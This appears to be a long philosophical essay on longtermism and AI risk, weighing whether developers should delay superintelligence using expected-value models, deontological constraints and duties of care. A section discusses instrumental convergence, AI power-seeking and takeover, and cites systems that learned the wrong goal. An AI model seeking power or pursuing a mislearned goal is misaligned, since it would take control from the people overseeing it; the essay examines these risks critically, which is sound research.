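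### The guillotine and the expense claim

The first premise of the stakes-sensitivity argument can't justify terrible crimes, however much the future matters. As the guillotine example showed, the premise doesn't apply when a serious side-constraint forbids the act.

Many deontologists already accept that you may kill an innocent person if that is the only way to save enough others. Suppose the threshold is a million lives. On the main estimate, giving $100 to AI safety does as much expected good as saving a trillion lives, a million times the threshold. If expected lives count towards the threshold, it would be permissible to kill someone if that were the only way to raise the $100. Greaves and MacAskill reply that prohibitions on atrocities are close to absolute, or at least that it takes more than *ex ante* goodness to justify breaking them. This blocks the conclusion, but critics can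 then ask why a tiny chance of an enormous benefit is enough to make a donation obligatory if it is not enough to make a killing permissible.

Their other reply is that some harmless option will nearly always do about as much long-term good. This reply is fairly strong when the harmful option is an atrocity, because stable institutions and public trust are useful for most long-term projects, and terror tends to destroy both.

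The premise does allow high stakes to override minor constraints. Suppose a small lie on an expense claim is a minor wrong, and a donor with $10,000 to give could add $100 by telling one. She doesn't have to lie, because her honest gift already does 99 percent of the good available. But if she has only $100 of her own and could add $900 by lying, her honest gift does a tenth of the good available, and the premise implies that she ought to lie. To avoid that conclusion, Greaves and MacAskill would have to count even small frauds as serious wrongs.

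### Can a trip to the shops be wrong?

In *The paralysis argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) argue that the constraint against doing harm, which critics of longtermism might hope to rely on, threatens to forbid almost everything.

Ruth's drive to the shops changes which people are born, and some of them will cause fatal accidents while others will save lives. A consequentialist can let these unforeseeable effects cancel out, but most non-consequentialists can't, because they accept two asymmetries. They think the reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing harm, and stronger than the reasons to provide an equally large benefit. The second asymmetry explains why a driver rushing to save five people from the tide may not run over someone on the path.

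MacAskill and Mogensen compare the shopping trip to rolling a pair of enchanted dice. A low roll saves a life, a high roll kills someone, and you get a dollar for rolling. It seems clear that a non-consequentialist should not roll.

An example with made-up numbers shows why staying at home comes out better. Suppose 1,000 distant deaths and 1,000 distant rescues will follow whatever Ruth does, but her choice affects who dies and who is rescued. She causes these deaths and rescues if she drives, and merely allows them if she stays at home. Suppose also that each rescue counts as 1, each death she allows as −1 and each death she causes as −10.

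Driving: 1,000 − 10,000 = −9,000.

Staying at home: 1,000 − 1,000 = 0.

A bag of groceries can't make up the difference, and saving a child from malaria can't either, because the child's descendants will affect the future in the same way. So Ruth should do as little as possible, which MacAskill and Mogensen regard as absurd.

Ignoring harms that pass through other people's choices doesn't help, because selling weapons to a murderous dictator is wrong even if a competitor would have sold them instead. Ignoring harms with complicated causes doesn't help either. Someone who presses a button on a magician's box, setting off millions of unknown mechanisms that kill an audience member, has killed that person.

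*The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (Unruh 2023) offers a better solution: when an act doesn't increase anyone's *ex ante* risk, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. Ruth's drive meets this condition for people in the distant future, since it is as likely to save any particular one of them as to kill them. MacAskill and Mogensen reject a similar proposal because of a case from Kamm, in which a town could buy an ambulance that will automatically run over a pedestrian when this is necessary to save more patients on board. They think it would be wrong for the town to use the ambulance even if it improves everyone's chances of survival. But it is much easier to accept that the town may use the ambulance than that nobody may go shopping.

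*The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), a blog post, considers limiting the constraint to harms that we intend or use as a means. This would permit Ruth to go shopping, but it would also permit the driver on the way to the beach to run over the person on the path, whose death would be only a side effect.

MacAskill and Mogensen favour a different response. If an act aims to improve the very long-run future, its expected benefits may be large enough to compete with the unforeseeable harms. Such acts can be permissible, but ordinary shopping trips remain impermissible unless they serve the same goal. On this view, escaping paralysis means that "your every motion must be at the service of posterity." Non-consequentialists who accept this can no longer object that consequentialism is too demanding. This doesn't trouble MacAskill and Mogensen, who never saw much merit in the objection.

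*Deontology the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this does not avoid the problem, because anyone who helps humanity survive also helps to cause all the harms that later people suffer. Preventing extinction differs from Ruth's drive, though, because it adds benefits that nobody would otherwise have had, while her drive replaces one set of distant benefits with another. With the weights above, preventing extinction could be permissible if the added benefits outnumbered the harms by more than ten to one. But anyone who accepts the procreation asymmetry will doubt that happy lives can offset the harms in this way.

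The post also argues that the asymmetry between harms and benefits can't be as strong as the Paralysis Argument requires, because then having a child would be wrong too, and most deontologists don't think it is.

Critics can therefore keep the demandingness objection if they narrow the constraint as Unruh proposes. But neither version of the constraint gives Ruth a reason to prefer buying bednets to funding pandemic prevention, unless the prevention work itself increases someone's risk. Otherwise, the narrower version allows both gifts, and the original counts against both.

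## Whether expected value favours caution or speed in building advanced AI

When the conditions of the stakes-sensitivity argument hold, one ought to choose a near-best option. AI developers therefore have a duty to be careful only if being careful is near-best. That depends both on how much safer a delay would make AI and on how much would be lost by delaying.

### Release now or in a year

Suppose a company has built an AI system that could cure nearly every disease and halt ageing. If the company releases it today, there is a 2 percent chance that it will kill everyone. Another year of safety work would lower that chance to 1.5 percent.

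Expected deaths avoided by waiting: 0.5% × 8 billion = 40 million.

Deaths during that year that the system would have prevented: about 60 million.

If we count only people alive today, releasing now is better by 20 million lives. But Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate is that 10¹⁴ people will live in the future if humanity survives.

Future lives saved by waiting: 0.5% × 10¹⁴ = 5 × 10¹¹.

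Waiting is now better by about 500 billion lives. It would still be better with far fewer future people. The break-even point is 4 billion, because 0.5 percent of 4 billion is 20 million, the number of lives in favour of speed. On the restricted estimate, 4 billion people are born every forty years.

Changing one number can reverse these verdicts.

| Change to the example | Existing people only | With 10¹⁴ future lives |
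|---|---|---|
| None | Release, by 20 million lives | Wait, by 500 billion |
| Waiting cuts the risk to 1% | Wait, by 20 million | Wait, by 1 trillion |
| The system would prevent only half of the year's deaths | Wait, by 10 million | Wait, by 500 billion |
| Waiting raises the risk to 2.1% | Release, by 68 million | Release, by 100 billion |

The case in the last row could arise if a less careful competitor caught up during the year. If only existing people count, waiting has to cut the risk by at least 0.75 percentage points to be worth it. If future people count too, almost any reduction in risk justifies waiting, and almost any increase makes it the wrong choice.

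Even if waiting is better by 500 billion lives, the company may have no duty to wait. If we measure benefits from a baseline in which humanity dies out, releasing now delivers 98 ÷ 98.5, or 99.5 percent, of the available benefit. Both options are near-best, so the company may choose either. If we instead measure from what would happen without extra effort, which is releasing now, releasing delivers no benefit and only waiting is near-best. Greaves and MacAskill thought the choice of baseline would matter little to their argument, but here it determines whether the company has a duty to wait. The second baseline seems more faithful to their idea, because a difference of 500 billion lives is a lot to have at stake even when the ratio between the options is close to one.

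Mogensen's Non-Requiring View leads to a different result. On this view, the happiness of people who don't yet exist can justify an act but never require it. The future lives would therefore make it permissible for the company to wait, despite the 20 million lives that count against waiting, but wouldn't oblige it to.

### Ten trillion lives a second

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* begins with what looks like an overwhelming argument for speed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

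But galaxies last for billions of years, so a year's delay loses less than a billionth of what humanity could achieve, whereas extinction loses all of it. This is why Bostrom thought one percentage point of safety was worth more than ten million years of delay. By the same reasoning, the hypothetical company's half a percentage point would be worth about five million years.

Bostrom already noted in 2003 that the answer changes for people who care only about those who exist now or will exist anyway. If nobody alive today would live to see space settled, each of them would lose about 40 years of life to extinction, which would be terrible but comparable to poverty and disease. If new medicine might let them live to see it, people who hold this view have to weigh the risk of those alive today dying of old age against the risk of them dying in a catastrophe, a calculation Bostrom did not do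 at the time.

### How long existing people would want to wait

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates the expected value of building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, sooner or later. He compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Without superintelligence, about 170,000 people die every day.

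In his simplest model, the only choices are to launch superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, people have an average of about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He assumes that with it, everyone would permanently have the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. That rate, about 0.07 percent a year, gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years.

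Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40.

So it does if the risk of extinction is below about 97 percent.

This figure comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the condition would be (1 − risk) × 60 > 40, and the highest risk worth taking would fall to 33 percent. If it also made life twice as good, the limit would rise to 67 percent.

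A real developer can also launch later, when the system is safer. In the next model, the risk falls by a constant fraction each year while people go on dying at the present rate. The delay that maximises life expectancy is

*t* = (1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p* is the initial risk, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, *m*₀ is the annual death rate before launch (1 in 40) and *m*₁ is the death rate afterwards (1 in 1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. The formula gives these delays:

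| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 2% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 8.8 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 25% | None | 3.3 years | 6.5 years |
| 50% | None | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 3 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The best delay before launch is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate, because fast progress soon finishes the safety work and very slow progress gives little reason to wait. When the risk is extremely high and never falls, the best choice is never to launch.

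Waiting a year would lower the hypothetical company's risk from 2 to 1.5 percent, but it would cut life expectancy from 1,372 years to 1,346. According to the model, the company should therefore launch today.

However, the model makes short delays look worse than they are. A constant death rate of 1 in 40 gives the right average lifespan, but it implies about 200 million deaths next year, more than three times the real number. Most people alive today are young enough to live for decades more. If risk falls by a quarter each year, some delay is better in the model only when the initial risk is above 7.8 percent. With the current death rate, that threshold drops to about 2.4 percent, so the company's choice becomes quite close.

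### Discounting, better lives and diminishing returns

Bostrom adds three more considerations. First, people may care less about years that are further off. Discounting future years by 3 percent a year reduces the value of a very long life much more than the value of the next few decades, so it favours waiting. Second, life after a successful launch may be better as well as longer, which favours speed. Third, extra years may be worth less to someone who already expects many. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, and ten more years seem to matter more to someone who would otherwise have 30 than to someone who would have 1,390.

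For an initial risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year, adding these considerations one after another has the following effect.

| Model | Best delay |
|---|---|
| Safety progress only | 8 months |
| Adding a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years |
| Adding a life twice as good after launch | None |
| Adding diminishing returns | About 1 year |

Reasonable people disagree about all of these settings, which together change the best date by a couple of years. The model therefore gives no single near-best date, which is a problem for anyone who wants to derive a duty from it. But the result gives some support to Bostrom's broader claim that, if only existing people count, very long delays are best only in a limited range of cases.

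Giving priority to the worse off usually shortens the best delay further. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose if the launch goes wrong, and many of them will not live long enough to benefit from a later one. But if years beyond about seventy add little to a life, the young have the most to lose, and the best delay becomes significantly longer. Bostrom rejects this "full cup" view. He thinks its appeal comes from the illness and loneliness that old age now tends to bring, and cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

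### Fast until the system exists, then slow

Safety has improved at a steady rate so far, but Bostrom thinks it is more likely to improve in bursts. Before a superintelligent system exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can test the system itself and use it to help with their work. He therefore expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown.

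On these assumptions, the best plan is often to pause for a few months or years just before full deployment. Speeding up beforehand can even be worthwhile, to reach the productive period sooner. Bostrom's motto for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

In the final model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is. The initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent. Researchers test the system each time they have cut its risk by another fifth, and it fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. These tests rarely distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one, but they tend to expose systems that are almost certain to kill everyone. The best policy is therefore to launch fairly soon if the system keeps passing and keep working if it keeps failing, rather than set a launch date in advance. This seems closer to a duty that a company could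 follow, if it is willing to act on a bad result.

### What existing people might care about

Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations. He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" matters, such as the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation. He says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, doubts that these disclaimers are enough. He accuses Bostrom of setting up a "motte-and-bailey", in which someone can advance the bold claim that humanity should hurry and, when challenged, retreat to the modest claim that hurrying would be best if only existing people's interests counted. Häggström holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this analysis first, since superintelligence may arrive before Bostrom analyses the other perspective.

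Commenters on the paper made similar complaints. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the narrow perspective, all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible view and that studying the parts separately is useful. In his 2003 paper, he had likewise examined the impersonal perspective on its own, though he thinks it is even further from how governments make decisions.

That is a good defence of the research but a weaker one of the comparison with surgery. A failed operation kills only the patient, whereas a failed launch would also prevent the birth of everyone who might have come later. The comparison fits only for readers who have already agreed to ignore those future people.

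Häggström also objects that the paper measures people's well-being and largely ignores their preferences. Häggström expects that most people would reject even a 1 percent chance of extinction in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. The paper does consider concern for others. An old woman may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they may want an earlier one for hers, and Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. Häggström points out that this covers only people alive today. If someone wants humanity to continue after her own death, no living person's wish for speed cancels that preference. Häggström also complains that the paper does not mention consent, which raises a separate question about what developers owe to the people they put at risk.

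Even a modest concern for future generations lengthens the best delay before launch. Suppose the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year. In the model, the best time to launch is after 8.8 years, with a 32 percent chance of killing everyone and a life expectancy of 774 years. If people could give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations, as one commenter proposed, they would wait about 22 years, and the risk at launch would fall to 16 percent.

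The same commenter compared a 97 percent chance that everyone dies with a plan to kill 97 percent of humanity so that the remaining 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. The simplest model treats the two alike, yet the plan is monstrous. Bostrom answered that the model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable. He added that killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that the plan would leave some people with far more life than others. He is right that the plan is worse in these ways. But it would also leave 240 million survivors who could have descendants. This gives anyone who cares about the future a strong reason to think the gamble is worse in that respect, which the model can't represent.

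Death is also the worst possible outcome in the models. Some commenters feared that a small group might use superintelligence to subjugate everyone else forever. If that is a serious possibility, even people who care only about themselves have more to lose than 40 years of life.

Finally, medicine might extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom calculates that if we became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90 percent within five years, waiting fifty years would carry less risk of death than waiting ten does now. Commenters complained that he treats this as a side case and never estimates how likely it is. He agreed that better longevity medicine would justify a longer delay, but said progress has been slow.

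### The cost of never building it

Permanently banning advanced AI could sacrifice far more expected value than delaying it. If humanity needs advanced AI to settle other star systems, then without it we would remain on Earth until a natural disaster drove us extinct. Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate for such a future is 10¹⁴ lives, compared with 10²⁴ in their main estimate. Never building advanced AI might therefore sacrifice all but one ten-billionth of the future's expected value, which is almost as large a loss as extinction.

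Someone who accepts these numbers should prefer even a 99 percent risk of extinction to a permanent ban.

Launch with a 99% risk: 1% × 10²⁴ = 10²² lives.

Never launch: 10¹⁴ lives.

But they should also prefer waiting to launching for as long as waiting makes the launch safer and doesn't stop it from happening, because a future of 10²⁴ lives is a reason to build advanced AI eventually, but not to build it soon.

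A temporary pause may become permanent, which Bostrom lists among many ways a pause could backfire. If the invented company's one-year wait had more than about a 0.5 percent chance of leading to a permanent ban, it would lose the whole benefit of cutting the risk from 2 to 1.5 percent. That threshold is low enough to be a concern, but the same reasoning applies to disasters that haste might cause, such as an accident that permanently turns the public against AI.

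The argument also depends on the doubtful empirical claim that humans need superintelligence to settle other star systems. They might do so without it, only much more slowly, and by the reasoning in *Astronomical Waste*, even a delay of a few million years would matter little.

The two losses differ as grounds for duty because extinction would kill eight billion people who want to live, but if humanity never leaves Earth, the people who might have lived elsewhere will never exist. On Mogensen's and Pummer's views, the happiness those people would have had gives nobody a duty to create them. People alive now would have a complaint if a ban denied them a cure for their diseases, but the size of that complaint doesn't depend on how many people could live beyond Earth.

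### A good future with nobody in it

The definition of value can reverse the argument for caution. AI Frontiers' essay *Suicidal Compassion* (September 2026) argues that people at AI companies who want to maximise total well-being might accept human extinction to achieve it.

The argument assumes impartiality, so if AIs are conscious, their happiness counts as much as ours. If they can also feel far more pleasure from the same resources and exist in far larger numbers, the best future may be one in which they use nearly everything. Human extinction would then be a catastrophe for us, but it would not necessarily cause a large loss of total happiness.

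If so, "existential catastrophe" is no longer the same as "human extinction", and a developer who reduces the risk of one may increase the risk of the other. Suppose that in the 2 percent case, the invented company's system replaces humanity with 10²⁰ happy minds. That is a million times more than the 10¹⁴ lives that waiting protects, so expected value would favour replacing humanity.

The stakes-sensitivity argument still wouldn't require anyone to bring it about, because the first premise would not apply. Killing eight billion people is about as serious a violation of a side-constraint as there could be. A near-best future also doesn't have to exclude humans. AI Frontiers describes a proposal by Carl Shulman and Bostrom to give AIs 99.99 percent of resources and humans the rest. Under a 90 percent threshold, a future that reserved a tenth of everything for humans could still be near-best.

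The essay's answer is that nobody can control the outcome so precisely. For example, voters might decide to limit the power of AIs permanently. Someone who thought this would prevent a vast amount of happiness might then release a system that could overrule the voters, knowing that it might also drive humanity extinct. This is a difficulty for anyone who relies on expected value alone, because a small extra chance of a vast happy population could outweigh the lives of everyone now alive.

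The essay's claims about who works at AI companies are less persuasive. AI Frontiers cites an estimate by Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, that about 10 percent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AIs would be morally superior. The rest of the evidence is largely friendships, marriages and past membership of the effective altruism movement, and the essay acknowledges that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction. Some of the movement's best-known work, including *Astronomical Waste*, argues for putting safety first.

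### Would a powerful AI try to take over?

All these calculations assume that advanced AI might destroy humanity. A main reason to think so is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so AIs with many different goals will seek it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) argues that the leading defences of this idea establish much less than is needed to support the argument that AI poses this risk.

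An agent may not pursue power even if power would help it achieve some of its goals, because it usually has other goals too. Money would help Thorstad with many of his aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An agent that does pursue power may not seek enough to disempower humanity permanently. Anyone who claims that AIs would go that far has to show it, and pointing to a slight flaw in their goals isn't enough. For example, an AI that cared a little too much about whether people drink green tea would be misaligned without being a threat.

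Researchers have documented cases in which AIs learned the wrong goal. One system learned to collect keys when it was supposed to open chests. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems, and that language models understand human instructions much better. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it said it would not, and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a model can give the right answer to a direct question and still act badly during a long task, when nobody is asking it such questions.

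His criticism of the mathematical arguments is stronger. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, for most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, an agent does better by keeping more options open. Being shut down leaves only one option, so most such agents would avoid it. Thorstad imagines replacing the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. Dreamland contains more options than the rest of the modelled world, so the same theorem implies that most agents would go there. Either adding a Dreamland is an easy way to make AIs safe, or counting options is a poor way to predict what a real AI would do.

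Thorstad thinks we can learn little from the theorem. There are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the street, so most ways of shuffling his values among those outcomes would make him a criminal. That doesn't mean he is lucky not to be one, because his upbringing and capacity for moral learning did not shape his values at random. The theorem doesn't show whether AI training is similarly reliable, which is an empirical question.

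If Thorstad is right, one important argument for expecting catastrophe is unproven, but that doesn't show that catastrophe is very unlikely. Suppose his doubts persuaded the invented company to divide its estimates of the risk by a hundred, to 0.02 percent now and 0.015 percent in a year. Waiting would then save only 400,000 existing people in expectation, so expected value would strongly favour speed if only existing people counted. But waiting would also save 5 billion future lives in expectation, so expected value would still favour caution if those lives counted too. The company would have to divide its original estimates by more than 8,000 before expected value favoured speed with future lives included.

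### What experts think the risk is

The most widely quoted figures come from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered one of the survey's questions gave a median probability of 5 percent, and a mean of 16.2 percent, that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey reports that four wordings of the question drew similar answers, with medians of 5 percent for three and 10 percent for the fourth.

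Some prominent people give higher estimates. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as putting the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as putting it at 10 to 25 percent. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5 percent, but people who attend such events are probably more worried than most.

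MIT's more recent *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 experts about a broader range of harms. They judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. These catastrophes need not threaten humanity's survival, so the figures can't simply replace the 2 percent in the example.

The 5 percent median is also inconclusive, because it includes disempowerment as well as death and the researchers' answers varied enormously. But it is high enough that, under fairly modest assumptions, waiting would be better for existing people. A one-year delay benefits them if it cuts the risk of death by more than about 0.75 percentage points. To achieve that, safety work during the year would have to remove 15 percent of the risk if it starts at 5 percent, but less than 4 percent of it if it starts at 20 percent.

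### Does waiting make AI safer?

The survey respondents estimated how likely a catastrophe is, but the decision whether to delay depends on how much a delay would reduce that likelihood. Bostrom assumes a rate of safety progress and works out what would follow, so his models don't provide independent evidence of the size of this reduction. His claim that safety progress will speed up once the real system exists is a reasonable guess, but it isn't based on measurements.

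An extra year of testing would probably bring some benefit, because researchers could find faults, fix them and check whether the repairs worked. But the benefit depends on what everyone else does in the meantime. Bostrom warns that a pause could drive work into secret or military projects, or let computing power accumulate and lead to a sudden, more dangerous advance. Pausing too early might also make people unwilling to pause again when it would do more good.

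He is most favourable to a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, since this needs no new enforcement agency and ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts any current lead at a few months. If the invented company is three months ahead of a rival whose system has a 4 percent chance of killing everyone, it can't guarantee a year of safety by pausing on its own, because the rival may release its system after three months and expose the world to the 4 percent risk instead of the 2 percent one.

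An international halt could prevent this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that avoiding extinction requires coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. Bostrom thinks such a halt would be harder to end, and that without strict enforcement the least cooperative states would carry on. He sees more promise in a limited deal, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI data centres are idle. A company that can't safely wait on its own might therefore do more good by pressing for such a deal than by delaying its own release.

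## What developers and governments owe to the people they put at risk

When Ruth buys bednets, some people go without the help that epidemic work would have given them, but she doesn't infect anyone. A company that releases an AI system with a 2 percent chance of killing everyone creates a new danger. Even if release has the highest expected value, the people it endangers can ask what gave the company the right to risk their lives.

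Greaves and MacAskill had choices like Ruth's in mind, and their first premise applies only when there are no serious side-constraints. If exposing eight billion people to a 2 percent risk of death violates such a constraint, the premise doesn't imply that the company must release its system, however much good the release would do. The constraint might also require the company to be careful even if the premise is false.

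### Harming people and failing to help them

Charlotte Unruh remarks that causing harm is intuitively worse than failing to produce a benefit, and most everyday judgements fit this view. Many people in rich countries could save a life by giving more to charity, but we don't usually judge them as harshly as a hit-and-run driver. The forum post *Longtermism* uses this remark to argue that few people would object, in principle, to protecting future generations from harms that we ourselves might cause.

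The philosopher Lazar, in *Duty and Doubt*, compares three choices involving runaway trolleys:

- A trolley is heading for ten people, and you can save them only by turning it onto a track where it will kill two others. You may turn it.
- One trolley is heading for ten people and another for your son. You can stop only one of them, and stopping it harms nobody. You may save your son.
- A trolley is heading for your son, and you can save him only by turning it onto a track where it will kill two people. You may not turn it.

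These verdicts, like those about the rescue, the lunch and the video games, are consistent if a reason's justifying strength can differ from its requiring strength. The reason to save ten people can justify killing two, but it can't require you to give up your son. The reason not to kill two people can require you to give him up.

Ignorance also affects the two duties differently, according to Lazar. Somewhere in the world, you could save someone from dying in the next five minutes with a phone call, but you have no duty to make it because you can't know whom to ring. If you kill someone in an accident you could not have foreseen, however, Lazar thinks you have still breached a duty to that person, even if you are fully excused. A developer whose system killed people would likewise have wronged them even if the system had seemed safe, and would have no excuse if the developer had known about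 the danger.

*Shouldn't it matter to the victim*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the distinction between doing and allowing harm may be too superficial to matter this much morally. The victim is dead in either case, whether the cause was the company's AI or a disease that the AI would have cured.

But the distinction doesn't have to matter much to change what the company should do. In the earlier example, waiting a year cuts the risk from 2 to 1.5 percent, but about 60 million people whom the system would have saved die during that year. Suppose a death the company causes counts *w* times as much as one it fails to prevent. If only people alive today count, the two options compare as follows.

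Release now: 160 million × *w*.

Wait a year: (120 million × *w*) + 60 million.

Waiting is better if *w* is more than 1.5. So anyone who thinks that causing a death is twice as bad as allowing one should want the company to wait, even though waiting loses 20 million lives in expectation.

The same weighting gives much less support to a permanent ban. Without the system, all eight billion people will eventually die of disease or old age, so a ban would be better than releasing the system now only if *w* were more than 50. This calculation treats a death at ninety as just as bad as a death at nine, and the threshold would be lower if deaths in old age counted for less.

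### The earlier objections, applied to the living

Ruth's gift to AI safety gave each person such a small chance of benefiting that, on some views of aggregation, their claims didn't count against the claims of people who were sure to die. A 2 percent risk of death is far larger than that chance. If driving 500 miles carries a one-in-a-million chance of death, then a 2 percent risk is equivalent to driving 10 million miles. Even the half a percentage point that the company could remove by waiting is equivalent to driving 2.5 million miles, and nobody is morally required to accept a danger like that to save a stranger.

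This doesn't settle the matter in favour of waiting, because a patient who will die this year without the company's system has an even stronger individual claim. If we add up both sets of claims without distinguishing harm from lost help, the patients' claims outweigh the others by 60 million lives to 40 million. The case for waiting depends on giving more weight to everyone else's claim not to be endangered than to the patients' claim to be helped.

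The non-identity problem doesn't arise for people who already exist. Unlike Hiroko's blind child, they don't depend for their existence on the choice that harms them. If the system kills a ten-year-old next spring, its release makes her worse off, because she would otherwise have grown up.

A limit on the duty to help others doesn't excuse the company either. On Unruh's view, someone who has helped others often enough may have no duty to do more, but even a person who gives half their income to charity may not drive drunk. Personal prerogatives don't give the company much protection. They allow a passer-by to stay outside a burning house, but not to start a fire for convenience. One rule that Lazar proposes lets people refuse a better option if it would place an unreasonable burden on them. Losing a year's revenue might ruin the company, but even that may not justify putting others at risk,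 since a parent may have to lose a son rather than kill two strangers to save him.

A duty of care towards living people doesn't need the stakes-sensitivity argument. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, thinks the case for caution is better made without appealing to the far future. Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Including 10¹⁶ future people raises the figure to 10 billion, but Häggström has come to see counting them as "an impractical detour" when AI might kill everyone now living by 2030. He doesn't conclude from the 8,000 deaths alone that a one-in-a-million risk is unacceptable, because he is wary of multiplying very small probabilities by very large numbers.

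The detour does make a difference once a system is fairly safe. Suppose the company has reduced the risk to 0.1 percent, and another year would reduce it to 0.09 percent.

Expected deaths avoided among the living: 0.01% × 8 billion = 800,000.

Future lives saved, on the restricted estimate: 0.01% × 10¹⁴ = 10 billion.

The year's delay would still let 60 million people die. The danger to living people would justify the delay only if causing a death were at least 75 times as bad as allowing one. At this point, only the future lives support much more caution, so a duty to keep waiting would have to rest on the stakes-sensitivity argument or another argument about future people.

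Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct*, gives another argument for a "duty of caution". Horseshoe crabs have survived for more than 450 million years without general intelligence, while humans have existed for about 300,000 and already threaten themselves with extinction. Klotz infers that even a well-aligned artificial general intelligence might be dangerous, and that its creators would owe it the conditions it needs to flourish. The comparison with crabs is a reason not to assume that more intelligence makes a species safer, but a developer can't use it to decide whether another year of testing is worthwhile.

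### Driving to the shops for chocolate

A constraint against imposing any risk would forbid ordinary activities. Lazar points out that many of us drive past other people at lethal speeds for trivial gains, such as a bar of chocolate. Häggström adds that crossing a street carries a tiny chance of setting off a global catastrophe, just as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start the First World War. He wouldn't object to an AI system with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending civilisation, which he thinks is lower than the chance that he ends it by crossing the street.

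Lazar's account can allow for this, because it discounts the reason against killing someone in proportion to the probability that you will. A fairly small benefit can then justify imposing a very small risk. Driving is also easier to justify because drivers impose roughly similar risks on one another, and in return they all get to use the roads. A farmer who has never used a computer doesn't expose AI developers to anything like the risk they impose on her. The developers would die in the catastrophe too, but so might a drunk driver in a crash, and that doesn't make drunk driving fair to other people on the road.

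How much the endangered people stand to gain matters too. Häggström imagines that you are in a taxi with two family members when a drawbridge starts to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. You would obviously refuse, because for someone with 40 years left to live, the jump would cut life expectancy by nearly five months to save five minutes.

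Häggström compares the taxi driver's case with OpenAI's decision about whether to release GPT-5, which was still ahead when he wrote the essay in August 2025. He notes that nobody had a reliable estimate of the risk from GPT-5, that far more was at stake, and that the taxi driver, unlike OpenAI, asked the people he would put at risk. He thinks these differences strengthen the developer's duty to be careful.

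The second difference could also support the opposite conclusion, because the passengers might have far more to gain. In Bostrom's models of when to launch superintelligence, a successful launch gives people about 1,400 more years of life. Many people would accept a 1 percent risk for that. GPT-5 offered nothing comparable, so the taxi is a better comparison for an ordinary product than for a system that could halt ageing. But the risk from an ordinary product may also be far below 1 percent.

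### Two percent, again and again

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that each of us has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of human extinction we would accept for the sake of continued AI development. His own is 2 percent. He argues that humanity faces many other threats and that AI might save us from them.

Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release separately. If OpenAI may take a 2 percent risk with one model, it may presumably take the same risk with the next, and so may its competitors.

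Chance of surviving 35 releases: 0.98³⁵ ≈ 49%.

For the total risk over 35 releases to stay at 2 percent, each release could carry a risk of only about 1 in 1,700. These calculations assume that the risks are independent. If they all depended on a single unknown fact, such as whether current safety methods work on very capable systems, surviving the early releases would be evidence that the later ones were safer. But if each new model is more capable than the last, we may learn little from the early releases about the later ones.

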